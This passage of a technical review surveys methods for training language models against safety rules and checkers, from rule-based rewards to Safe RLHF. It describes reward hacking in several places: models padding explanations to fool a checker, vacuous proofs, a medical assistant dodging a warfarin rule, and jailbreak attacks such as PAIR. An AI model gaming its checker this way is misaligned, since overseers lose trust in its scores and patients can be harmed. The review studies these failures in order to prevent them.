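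| Later tuning data | Before | After tuning on all examples | After removing the riskiest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 11% | 61.75% | 32.5% |
| Dolly | 11% | 80.5% | 47% |

The size of the damage varies between models. With the same Alpaca examples, the older Llama 3 8B went only from 12.75% to 23.75%.

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues looked at Llama 3 8B's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it reads and writes. The tuned model still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but its general tendency to comply had changed. This makes sense for a data set in which every instruction gets an answer rather than a refusal.

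Their remedy is to filter the new data before training. They took 100 harmful prompts, each with one compliant answer and one refusal, and computed the average difference in activations between the two. That difference gives a direction for compliance. They then scored every new training example by how far its answer would push the model in that direction, and removed the highest-scoring fifth. Filtering roughly halved the harmful-answer rate on Alpaca, but the rate was still well above its level before training (last column of the table).

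A symbolic checker could not easily do this filtering, because a recipe or a travel tip breaks no safety rule and the checker would approve it. Ordinary content filters would approve it too. When Zhang and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the 1,000 Dolly examples that Llama Guard rated least unsafe, the harmful-answer rate rose from 11% to 55.25%. It fell to 3.25% when they used the 1,000 examples that their own method rated least risky.

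Harmless tuning does not always do such damage. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen2.5 7B to sort news articles by topic. With only harmless examples, the harmful-answer rate on another test, HarmBench, rose from 7% to just 8%. When a tenth of the examples were harmful, it rose to 95%. The two papers used different models, tests and training settings, so the comparison is loose. But Zhang and colleagues found that open-ended questions with long answers did the most harm, and topic labels are very short answers. On that evidence, a hospital would take a greater risk by tuning its model to write letters than by tuning it to sort them.

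Wang and colleagues' remedy, PACT, adds a term to the loss during the later tuning. To design it, they compared the safety-trained model with its pretrained version on harmful prompts and picked the 50 tokens whose probability the safety training had raised most. These include "I", "cannot", "but" and "provide", which are common in refusals. The added term keeps the relative probabilities of these tokens close to those of the safety-trained model and leaves the other tokens mostly unconstrained. When a tenth of the examples in the news task were harmful, PACT reduced the harmful-answer rate from 95% to 13.5%, while accuracy at sorting the news fell only from 89.9% to 89.1%. On school mathematics with the same share of harmful examples, the rate fell from 94.5% to 29.5%, which is still four times the original 7%.

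A model can also be repaired after tuning. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the individual units of the network, called neurons, whose activity best separates harmful from harmless prompts. It groups neurons that respond alike and trains one shared adjustment for each group, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Groups found once in the original model can be reused for any version tuned later. Across ten such versions, the average success rate of attacks meant to bypass the model's safety training fell from 53.8% to 0.8%.

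None of these three remedies has been tried on a model whose safety training came from a symbolic checker. All three protect or restore refusals, and Behrouzi and colleagues train on harmful prompts paired with refusals. But under the warfarin rule, a good answer to a patient with a sore knee recommends an ice pack or a safer painkiller, and it might not contain "cannot" or any other typical word of refusal. The request is also harmless, so neurons that respond to harmful prompts might not activate. Holding 50 refusal tokens steady might not prevent the model from forgetting which drugs interact.

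The researchers who trained the driving, robot-planning and clinical models all measured safety at the end of training, and none of them tuned the finished model on other data and tested it again. It is therefore unknown how long safety learned from a checker lasts under further tuning. On present evidence, the safest order is to do the checker-based training last, or to repeat it after each later round of tuning. Repeating it takes mainly computing time, because a program can generate and rank new pairs without new human judgements. In the clinical study, one round of tuning, sampling and scoring took five to six GPU-hours.

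## Rewarding answers by explicit rules, and how models exploit the checker

Ranking answers before training limits the model to learning from existing texts. In reinforcement learning, the checker scores new answers throughout training, and over thousands of attempts the model can find answers that score well for reasons the developer never considered. Researchers call this reward hacking, in which the training score rises while the quality it should measure falls.

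### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at OpenAI turned a written policy into a reward. Their example policy covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and specified how the model should respond to each kind of request: a brief refusal for criminal advice, a sympathetic refusal for messages about self-harm, and an answer for harmless requests.

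The method splits the policy into 21 propositions about the answer, such as "contains a short apology", "states that it cannot comply" and "criticises the user". A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true, and the largest model tested was right about 94% of the time.

Rules then determine which combinations are desirable. For example, a reply about self-harm must encourage the user to seek professional help, but a refusal to write malicious software should not. The rules sort answers into five classes: ideal, acceptable with flaws in style, unacceptable, illogical, and containing disallowed content. This is logic in the looser sense, because the rules are explicit but a language model does the grounding.

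The total reward is

R_total = R_help + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

R_help is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness. Each φ is the probability of either a proposition or a class, and each w is the weight of the corresponding φ.

In a made-up example with three propositions and three of the classes, a user asks for a program that steals passwords, and the model replies, "I can't help with that, and you should be ashamed of asking." The assumed probabilities are 0.98 that the answer refuses, 0.90 that it is judgmental and 0.01 that it contains disallowed content. The weights are 1 for an ideal answer, −1/3 for an unacceptable one and −1 for disallowed content, as in a variant that Mu and colleagues tested.

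- An ideal answer refuses, is not judgmental and contains nothing disallowed: 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.097.
- An unacceptable answer is judgmental but contains nothing disallowed: 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891.
- The probability of disallowed content is 0.01.

These add up to 0.998, so dividing by the total barely changes them. The rule score is 0.097 × 1 − 0.893 × 1/3 − 0.010 × 1 = −0.21. The table compares this answer with two others, using invented scores for helpfulness:

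| Answer | Refuses | Judgmental | Disallowed | Rule score | R_help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.2 | 1.11 |
| The judgmental refusal | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.01 | −0.21 | 0.4 | 0.19 |
| A working program | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | −1.00 | 2.5 | 1.50 |

The rules rank the answers correctly, but the working program still gets the highest total because people who judge only helpfulness would like it. The weights on the rules are too small to offset this reward model's score.

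Mu and colleagues therefore fitted the weights. For each of about 6,700 prompts, they had a model write four answers: one ideal, two flawed and one with disallowed content. For every pair in which the rules rank one answer above the other, the loss is

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better)),

which is zero only when the better answer leads by at least 1. In the example, the loss for the plain refusal and the working program is 1 + 1.50 − 1.11 = 1.39. Multiplying all three weights by 4 changes the totals to 3.85, −0.44 and −1.49, and the loss is then zero for every pair. With at most 23 weights for each type of response, the fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop. Hand-set weights generally produced more over-refusal than fitted ones, although they could also make the model safer.

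The ideal answers also served as examples for instruction tuning, so the experiment shows how the two kinds of training work together. Training on the examples without the rule-based reward made the model moderately safer, though not as safe as training with both did. When the model was trained with the reward but not the examples, it was safe but refused more requests that it should have answered.

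### How much the rules helped

The main comparison used models about the size of GPT-4. The researchers judged the answers without knowing which model had written them:

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety judgements | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

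F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, 2ab / (a + b), which is high only when both are high. The rule-based model scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for the model trained on human safety judgements, because it refused far fewer harmless requests. But it also produced more disallowed content, so a clinic that cares more about dangerous answers than about needless refusals could reasonably prefer the model trained on human judgements.

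The 97.3% also makes the method look better than it is, because only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a refusal. The reported margins of error suggest that the percentage was taken over all the prompts, which would mean about ten answers contained disallowed content. If all ten were replies to those 70 prompts, the model failed on about one in seven of them. A larger test used 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. Llama Guard flagged unsafe content in 4.8% of the rule-based model's answers, 1.2% of the answers from the model trained on human judgements and 14.3% of those from the helpfulness-only model.

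The first version of the human baseline refused every harmless prompt in the test, because only a third of the harmless prompts in its training data came with a refusal that people had rated badly. The researchers added more such refusals and retrained it, but the result may still understate what careful human data can achieve. A rule-based reward avoids this gap because it penalises every needless refusal the model writes during training. When the researchers added the rules to a reward model trained on the human judgements, over-refusals fell by 16 percentage points.

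The rule-based model lost little accuracy. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, it scored 74.4% and the helpfulness-only model scored 75.9%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the scores were 38.8% and 38.5%. Both differences could be noise.

Mu and colleagues designed the method for a company that regularly retrains its chatbot as its policies change. The paper does not report whether OpenAI used it for any released model. The example policy covers only a few kinds of harm, and the test does not include a rule like the one about warfarin, where the right response is different advice rather than a refusal. The method could accommodate such a rule, since "recommends a drug that interacts with one the user takes" can be a proposition.

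### Feedback on individual tokens

A single reward for a whole answer does not show which sentences raised or lowered it. *RLSF* (Jha, Jana and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with reinforcement learning from symbolic feedback. The model writes an answer, and a symbolic tool such as a compiler or a solver checks it. If the tool finds a fault, it returns a certificate that records what is wrong and where. A program turns the certificate into a reward for each token, and training uses these rewards to make the faulty parts less likely.

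In one of their tasks, a model translates English instructions into C++. The compiler lists the lines with errors, so the tokens on those lines can receive a lower reward than the rest. Test cases also measure whether the program does what the instructions describe. For CodeGemma 2B, a small model from Google, this training raised functional correctness by 31.43% over instruction tuning alone. The other four tasks were three chemistry problems and the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24.

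None of these tasks concerns safety, and the method requires answers in a formal language that the tool can split into parts and check. It would suit an assistant that places drug orders as structured commands, since a program could mark the exact field that names ibuprofen. For ordinary prose, a classifier would have to supply the labels, and a wrong label could make the method penalise the words of a useful warning.

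### Rewarding refusals at the right time

*AlphaAlign* takes the opposite approach and reduces the safety check to almost nothing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, gave the model prompts labelled only as harmful or harmless. The model first reasons about whether the request is safe and then answers. A program compares the answer with a list of refusal phrases, such as "Sorry, I can't comply", and assigns the reward:

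| Request | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +r | 0 |
| Harmless | −r | 0, plus a bonus if the answer is more helpful than average |

Here r is a fixed amount, and every correctly formatted answer also earns a separate reward. A learned reward model calculates the bonus by comparing several answers to the same prompt. The bonus is never negative, so a mediocre but honest attempt at a harmless request still scores higher than a refusal.

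Training took fewer than 200 steps. PAIR, in the table, is an attack that repeatedly rewrites a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. The harmless questions were chosen to resemble harmful ones.

| Model | PAIR attacks that succeeded | Harmless questions answered | Change in school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 67.7% → 4.6% | 88.9% → 91.3% | +4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.8% → 0.6% | 88.9% → 91.3% | −8.3 points |
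| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.4% → 0.2% | 96.3% → 93.1% | +2.9 points |

The safety gains are large for such a simple check, but Zhang and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that AlphaAlign breaks the trade-off between safety and usefulness. Llama became much worse at mathematics, and the larger Qwen model refused more harmless questions than before.

The evaluation also reuses part of the training reward, applying the refusal matcher before Llama Guard classifies the answer, so some of the apparent improvement could come from the model learning to write the expected phrases. The matcher checks only the final answer, and the reward places no direct constraint on the reasoning, so harmful details could appear there without penalty. Zhang and colleagues list the simple string matcher among the method's limitations.

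For the warfarin rule, this reward checks the wrong thing. A question about a sore knee is harmless, so any answer that isn't a refusal passes the safety check, including one that recommends ibuprofen. The helpfulness bonus might even favour that answer.

### Training against deliberately faulty checkers

Outside mathematics and code, developers reward answers with lists of criteria, learned judges or hand-written programs. Usually nobody can measure how accurate such a checker is, so the reward could rise because the answers improved or because the model exploited the checker. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where the truth is known exactly, then trained models against deliberately damaged checkers.

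In this task, programs decide whether an AI agent may use a tool. A program might, for example, block an unauthenticated intern from emailing passwords to a public website. Each request is described by ten facts, including the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains personal data, which gives 124,416 possible combinations, or contexts. The model receives the rules, one request and the decision, and explains in two to four sentences which facts led to it.

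A computer can work out the decision for all 124,416 contexts, so it can also find the true reasons. A set of facts is sufficient if no change to the other facts could alter the decision, and minimal if removing any fact would make it insufficient. The exact checker scores an explanation by the F1 of precision, the share of the cited facts that belong to a minimal sufficient set, and recall, the share of such a set that the explanation cites. It deducts points for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

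Suppose three facts explain a decision, and the model cites all three plus five irrelevant ones. Its recall is 1, but its precision is 3/8 = 0.375, so its score is 2 × 0.375 × 1 / 1.375 ≈ 0.55.

The researchers first gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, ordinary instruction tuning. It then scored 0.731 on 96 held-out episodes, each with one request under a set of rules the model had never trained on. From that starting point, they trained it for 150 steps against each checker. The exact checker also scored every answer without affecting the training. Two numbers in the last column of the table come from two runs.

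| Checker used for training | What it gets wrong | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant facts in the explanation | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Also ignores irrelevant facts, but scores recall | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the word for the decision | 0.714 |
| Random errors, 5% per fact | Misreads whether the explanation cites a fact | 0.821 |
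| Random errors, 15% per fact | The same | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random errors, 30% per fact | The same | 0.641 |
| One rule missing | Works from an incomplete set of rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse groups | Confuses related facts | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model as judge | Uses a language model to find the cited facts | 0.865 |

Training on the exact reward raised the average score from 0.731 to 0.871. Training with checkers that did not penalize irrelevant facts left the model worse than before. In the first run with the sufficiency checker, the checker scored the final answers at 0.940, while their true score fell to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant facts. A set of facts that explains a decision still explains it when irrelevant facts are added, so the model could easily get full marks by citing everything.

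The number of cited facts rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, but the word count did not increase, so a developer who monitored only length would have missed the change. An assistant could exploit a medical checker in a similar way. If the checker rewards a warning about bleeding but does not penalise irrelevant warnings, the assistant could attach every warning it knows to every answer, and patients would have trouble finding the one that mattered.

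Outcome-only checking failed because it gave the model almost nothing to learn from. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training compared each score with the average of the eight. Since the prompt already contained the decision, nearly every answer stated it correctly and received the same score. In 137 of the 150 steps, all eight scores were equal and the model learned nothing. Once violations became rare, a yes-or-no check of the warfarin rule would also give most answers the same score, which is why it yields few pairs for DPO.

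Random errors reduced what the model learned without giving it a particular trick to exploit. With a 15% chance of misreading each of ten facts, the checker misreads at least one of them in about 80% of answers (1 − 0.85¹⁰). In an earlier set-up with larger, unlimited updates and smaller groups, the true score fell to 0.083 in the run with 15% errors, and to 0.401 even in one run with the exact checker. A fall in the true score can therefore come from the training settings as well as from the checker.

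Most surprisingly, training against checkers with a missing rule did no measurable harm. When the researchers removed the most influential rule from one set, the checker got the decision wrong in 10.1% of all contexts, or about 12,600. But training depends mainly on which answers score higher than others, and the incomplete checker still ranked most explanations correctly. A shield blocks actions based on the decision itself, so the same checker would be a poor choice for that purpose.

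### Auditing a checker before training

Arunkumar and colleagues could often predict these outcomes without training a model. For 60 contexts, they generated explanations of known quality: faithful, half complete, padded with every fact, without reasons, with the wrong decision, or citing only irrelevant facts. They then measured each checker's selection error, which is how often it scored the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half an error. The selection error is 0 for a perfect checker and 0.5 for one that ranks at random.

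In this audit, the selection error was 0.504 for the outcome-only checker, 0.208 for the sufficiency checker, and only 0.042 for the checker missing the influential rule. The last result is consistent with the harmless training runs.

The audit also records whether the checker scores explanations too high or too low on average. A checker that scores too high is more dangerous, because a model can find answers that earn undeserved rewards. In the original experiments, the loss in true score compared with exact training roughly followed

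loss ≈ β · s · u,

where s is the selection error, u is the share of training steps that provide any signal, and β is 1.81 for checkers that score too high and 0.77 for those that score too low. For the first sufficiency run, an audit on the training tasks gave s = 0.209, and u was 0.547. The formula predicts a loss of 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, and the observed loss was 0.204. It does worse for the outcome-only run, predicting about 0.07 when the actual loss was 0.158.

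The formula fits those experiments partly because the researchers chose β to match them. When they repeated the work with different software, settings and a second small model, Phi-3.5-mini, the pattern held but the sizes of the effects changed. The sufficiency checker did damage in all ten repeat runs, and in seven the damage was clearly larger than chance would explain. The loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, including numerical precision and the number of trained parameters, but none accounted for it.

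A more capable model may exploit the checker more, but the evidence is mixed. In one repeat, Phi-3.5-mini lost only 0.017 under the sufficiency checker when it had received little instruction tuning beforehand, and 0.087 when it had received more. Qwen3-4B did not lose more after extra tuning.

Other limits make it hard to apply these results to chat assistants. All the models had about four billion parameters or fewer, because an eight-billion-parameter model did not fit in the available memory. Several checkers, including the language-model judge, had only one run in the original set. The task was to explain access decisions, where every relevant fact is on a list.

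A test on 14 real access policies shows how an aggregate score can hide an exploit. The model trained to pad had the highest F1 of all the models on the five held-out policies, at 0.779, even though its precision was among the lowest, at 0.702. Its F1 was high because it cited nearly everything, which raised its recall to 0.965.

### A small audit of the warfarin rule

We can do the same audit by hand on answers to a patient on warfarin who asks about a sore knee. Suppose a pharmacist rates the true quality of four trial answers between 0 and 1, and a simple checker gives 0 to any answer that recommends "ibuprofen" by name and 1 to everything else. An improved checker also gives 0 to answers that recommend Advil, which contains ibuprofen.

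| Trial answer | True quality | Simple checker | Improved checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests an ice pack and explains when to see a doctor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Declines to discuss pain | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends Advil | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends ibuprofen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In five pairs, the two answers differ in true quality. The simple checker ranks two of these pairs correctly and ties the other three. Each tie counts as half an error, so the checker's selection error is 1.5 / 5 = 0.3. It also scores the answers 0.375 too high on average, and the model could exploit this by switching to brand names.

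The improved checker gives equal scores only to the ice pack and the refusal, which results in a selection error of 0.1. A larger table of drugs cannot remove this last error, because the rule does not distinguish good advice from a refusal. A separate reward for helpfulness can break the tie, provided it is too small to outweigh the penalty for a dangerous recommendation.

Such an audit finds only the faults that someone thinks to test for. If nobody writes a trial answer that mentions Advil, the simple checker's measured error falls to 1 in 6, or about 0.17, and the checker seems better than it is.

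### Specifications that rule out nothing

Even a perfectly accurate checker can reward empty work if the model can influence what the checker tests. This can happen when a model writes both a claim and its proof. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a specification states what a function requires of its input and what it guarantees about its output. The verifier tries to prove that the code meets the specification.

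A good specification for a function that returns the larger of two numbers requires the result to equal one of the inputs and to be at least as large as both. A model could instead specify only that the result equals itself. The verifier would accept this because it is true of every function, but the proof would give no information about the code. The model could also require an impossible input, such as a number smaller than itself. Any guarantee would then hold because no input could meet the requirement. Logicians call such statements vacuous, and a reward based only on successful proofs would give them full credit.

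Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to write Dafny specifications for existing code, using the verifier's feedback as a reward. Besides checking whether the proof succeeds, their evaluation compares each specification with a reference and separately counts those that are both verified and stronger than the reference. A vacuous specification would pass the verifier but fail this comparison, because it guarantees less than any useful reference does.

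The comparison depends on the quality of the reference. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the specifications in the training data, and people only spot-checked the finished proofs. If the reference omits an important guarantee, a specification could beat the reference and still omit it. Yan and colleagues also propose a stricter safeguard, which translates the user's request and the code into specifications separately and then proves that the two specifications are equivalent. An empty description of the code would not match a meaningful description of the request. The safeguard still relies on an accurate translation of the request.

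The warfarin rule, G(w → G ¬i), also holds vacuously in every conversation where the user never mentions warfarin. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on complete conversations with simulated users and rewards it whenever the rule holds. The assistant could earn the reward by never asking about medicines, since fewer users would then mention warfarin. It could go on recommending ibuprofen to people whose prescriptions it had not asked about.

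A second rule can close this gap:

¬i W q

Here q is true at a turn if the user says which medicines they take, and W is the "weak until" operator. The rule forbids recommending ibuprofen until the user has given this information. The developer should also report how often w was true in the training conversations. If the rule held in 99% of conversations but w was true in only 1%, the result would provide almost no evidence about patients on warfarin.

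### A procedure for training with a checker

Arunkumar and colleagues recommend auditing the checker before training and adding a precision term to any reward that pays for completeness. Combined with the lessons from the other experiments, this suggests the following procedure for a rule such as the one about warfarin:

1. Write trial answers of known quality. These should include good advice, a refusal, a direct violation, a violation in different words, a correct warning, and an answer padded with every possible warning. Include conversations in which the user mentions warfarin several turns earlier.
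2. Calculate the selection error and the average amount by which the checker scores answers too high. Repair the checker if a bad answer ties with or beats a good one, then repeat the audit with new trial answers.
3. Run a short pilot and count the prompts for which all the model's answers receive the same score. If most of them do, add harder prompts or a more graded reward before spending money on full training.
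4. Train the model, and regularly have pharmacists score a random sample of its answers without seeing the checker's scores. Their judgement takes the place of the exact checker, which does not exist for free text.
5. Track specific habits as well as average scores. For this rule, useful counts include refusals, warnings per answer, brand names, vague phrases such as "an anti-inflammatory", and questions about the user's medicines.
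6. Stop if the checker's score rises while the pharmacists' score falls. Find the kind of answer that caused the gap, add it to the audit, repair the checker and resume from a version of the model saved before the habit appeared.

The fourth step takes the most work. If the pharmacists read 300 answers and find no violations, the true rate could still be about 1%. They would learn more by reading the answers most likely to reveal an exploit, such as those with the highest rewards and those in which one of the tracked counts has suddenly changed.

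## Maximising helpfulness under a limit on harm

Mu and colleagues fitted the weights on their rules before reinforcement learning began and then kept them fixed. But the right weight depends on how the model behaves, which changes during training. Constrained training instead adjusts the weight automatically, raising it while harm exceeds the developer's limit and lowering it once harm is within the limit.

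### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) applied this method from reinforcement learning to language models. Annotators first labelled each answer as safe or harmful after considering 14 kinds of harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so clear instructions for a crime could rank high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness. Separating the two questions raised agreement among annotators to 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

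The helpfulness rankings train the reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a separate cost model C. For a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful answer, the cost model's loss is

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · C(y₂))

where s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term gives the more harmful answer a higher cost. The other two push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it, so zero marks the boundary.

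The language model then trains with PPO. It writes an answer, both models score it, and the update in effect favours answers with a high value of (R − λC) / (1 + λ), where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates from growing with λ. A KL term keeps the model close to its starting point, and another term continues ordinary instruction tuning on the original examples.

The program alternates these updates with updates to the multiplier:

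ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − d)

Here d is the limit, α is a step size, and the average cost is a moving average over recent answers. In the last two rounds of training, Dai and colleagues used d = −3 and α = 0.04. Starting from λ = 1, an average cost of −1 would raise λ to about 1.08, and an average of −5 would lower it to about 0.92.

The researchers started from Alpaca 7B, an instruction-tuned version of Meta's first LLaMA model, and ran three rounds of training, collecting new answers and rankings for each. From the second round, they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers. On their own test prompts, the share of answers that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The model's helpfulness, as rated by human judges, rose by 364 points on the Elo scale used in chess. A lead of that size corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons.

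These are large gains, but helpfulness was measured by judges' preferences, which do not test factual accuracy. In the last two rounds, the cost model also misclassified the safety of about one answer in seven. The method covered only single exchanges, so it would need to be extended to handle a rule about what a user said several turns ago.

Dai and colleagues compared the moving multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. In theory, one fixed weight should lead to the same best policy as the constraint. That weight may have fallen between the values they tested, or changing the weight during training may have helped the model learn. With a moving multiplier, the developer also doesn't have to train a separate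 model for every candidate weight.

### What a limit on average cost permits

Dai and colleagues first wrote the goal as a limit on every answer: C(x, y) ≤ 0 for all prompts x and all answers y the model might give. They replaced it with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the safety of every possible answer. The difference is large, as three made-up models show:

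| Model | Costs of its answers | Average cost | Share of answers above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% cost 10; 99% cost −0.2 | −0.098 | 1% |
| B | 20% cost 0.1; 80% cost −0.1 | −0.06 | 20% |
| C | 10% cost 10; 90% cost −5 | −3.5 | 10% |

All three models satisfy a limit of 0, although each gives harmful answers. Model C also satisfies the stricter limit of −3, because its very safe answers have costs far below zero that offset the costs of its harmful ones. Good answers can't offset a harmful one under a rule such as "never recommend ibuprofen to someone on warfarin", since ninety good answers to other people don't protect the patient who received the harmful one.

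A limit on the probability of a violation, which counts each harmful answer as 1 and any other as 0, removes the offsetting. All three models would fail a limit of 0.5%. However, this measure does not account for severity, so B would rank worst even though its harmful answers only just count as harmful. A developer who cares about both frequency and severity could set one limit on the probability of any violation and a stricter one on the probability of a severe violation.

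Both kinds of limit also average over prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 comes from a warfarin patient who wants pain relief, and the model recommends ibuprofen to 78% of these patients. The overall violation rate is 0.78%, so the model meets a 1% limit without any safety training. A checker can identify the conversations in which the user has mentioned warfarin, so that the developer can apply the limit to those conversations alone.

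Another option is to constrain the whole distribution of costs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes *RAD*, a 2026 successor to Safe RLHF that takes this approach. RAD replaces the limit on the average cost with a requirement that one distribution of costs dominate another, which a low average alone cannot satisfy.

### How a penalty becomes a shield

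When the objective includes a KL term, a shield that forbids an action is the limiting case of a penalty that discourages it.

For a single prompt and a fixed λ, training tries to maximise

Σ π(y) · [r(y) − λc(y)] − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where both sums run over all possible answers y and the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total, so the derivative with respect to π(y) must be the same for every answer:

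r(y) − λc(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − β = constant

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) − λc(y)) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a warfarin patient asks about a sore knee, and the model chooses among three answers. Recommending ibuprofen has a starting probability of 0.5, a reward of 2 and a cost of 1. A safer painkiller has a starting probability of 0.3 and a reward of 1, and an ice pack has a starting probability of 0.2 and a reward of 0. Neither has any cost. With β = 1, the best policy for each λ is:

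| Answer | λ = 0 | λ = 3 | λ ≈ 5.9 | λ without bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen | 78% | 15% | 1% | 0% |
| Safer painkiller | 17% | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| Ice pack | 4% | 17% | 19% | 20% |

When the cost is 0 or 1, the penalty multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by exp(−λ/β) and leaves the ratio between the safe answers unchanged. As λ grows without bound, the policy approaches the first-column policy with ibuprofen removed and the other two probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. An exact shield that discards forbidden answers from the unconstrained policy and rescales the rest gives the same result.

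The probabilistic shield of Yang, Marra and colleagues also fits this pattern. If the cost of an answer is −log P(safe), the penalty multiplies the answer's probability by P(safe) raised to the power λ/β. When λ = β, the result is their formula applied to the unconstrained optimum, and a larger λ makes the shield stricter.

With a limit of 1%, the best policy in the example gives the unsafe answer exactly 1% of the time, because that answer earns the highest reward. With a limit of zero, no finite multiplier λ is enough to meet the limit, so λ would keep rising for as long as the program could detect violations.

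The formula also assumes that training can give each answer to each prompt any probability. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts. Unlike an exact shield, training a model not to recommend ibuprofen to patients on warfarin may therefore also make it less likely to recommend the drug to people who can take it safely.

### A fixed penalty that switches off

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replaced the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is over the limit. Leaving out the KL term, their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

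E[R] − λ · max(E[C] − d, 0).

In the sore-knee example, an ordinary penalty with λ = 10 would reduce the ibuprofen share to about 0.02%. The new penalty with the same λ would leave it at the 1% limit, because the penalty is zero below 1% and the reward pushes the share back up. Any λ above about 5.9 gives this result, so the developer does not need to tune it precisely.

Pandit and colleagues prove that if no reward is larger than R_max in absolute value and the weight λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε. If rewards can be negative, this minimum weight should be twice as large, since the rewards of two policies can then differ by 2R_max. Even the smaller bound requires a large weight, such as λ = 500 for rewards of up to 5 and ε = 0.01. In their experiments they chose a moderate weight by trial, so the theorem doesn't cover the models they trained. They acknowledge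 that the method limits the average cost, not the cost of each answer.

Their second change was to replace Safe RLHF's cost model, because they found that its scores depended more on alarming words than on meaning. For example, it rated as unsafe an answer that told a novelist's character to call a locksmith. The replacement is a classifier based on Llama 2 7B, which they trained on 2,500 prompts and answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe.

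Both cost models then classified Safe RLHF's answers to 1,000 prompts. The new classifier accepted 786 answers, and experts agreed that 714 of them were safe. The old cost model accepted only 94, of which 86 were safe. About 91% of the answers each model accepted were safe, but the old one rejected hundreds of other safe answers. A policy trained against such a cost model would learn to avoid harmless topics.

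The size of the gap is suspicious, though. Safe RLHF trains the policy to get low scores from its cost model, so the same model should accept most of the policy's answers. Different prompts, or a mistake in converting the scores into verdicts, could explain some of the gap.

Pandit and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They argue that because five answers to one prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, the comparisons outweigh the labels and can push a safe answer's cost above zero. But Dai and colleagues' published loss includes both answers' labels in every comparison, so the weight of the labels grows as fast as that of the comparisons. Dai and colleagues also tried a plain safety classifier as the source of cost and found that it reduced harm much less than their combined cost model. The two papers used different data and penalties, so neither result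 settles which kind of cost model is better.

In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, CS-RLHF beat Safe RLHF in about 59% of cases for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting ties as half. These modest gains are better evidence than the most striking result, which relied on CS-RLHF's own cost model to judge safety. That model rated 106 of 120 CS-RLHF answers to jailbreak prompts (requests disguised to get past safety training) as safe, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF.

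### A limit that holds with high confidence

Even a limit on the average can fail unnoticed, because the program estimates the average from a sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a test that a model must pass before release. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside, trains on the others and then measures the cost of the model's answers to the prompts it set aside. The model passes only if

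average cost + t · s / √m ≤ d.

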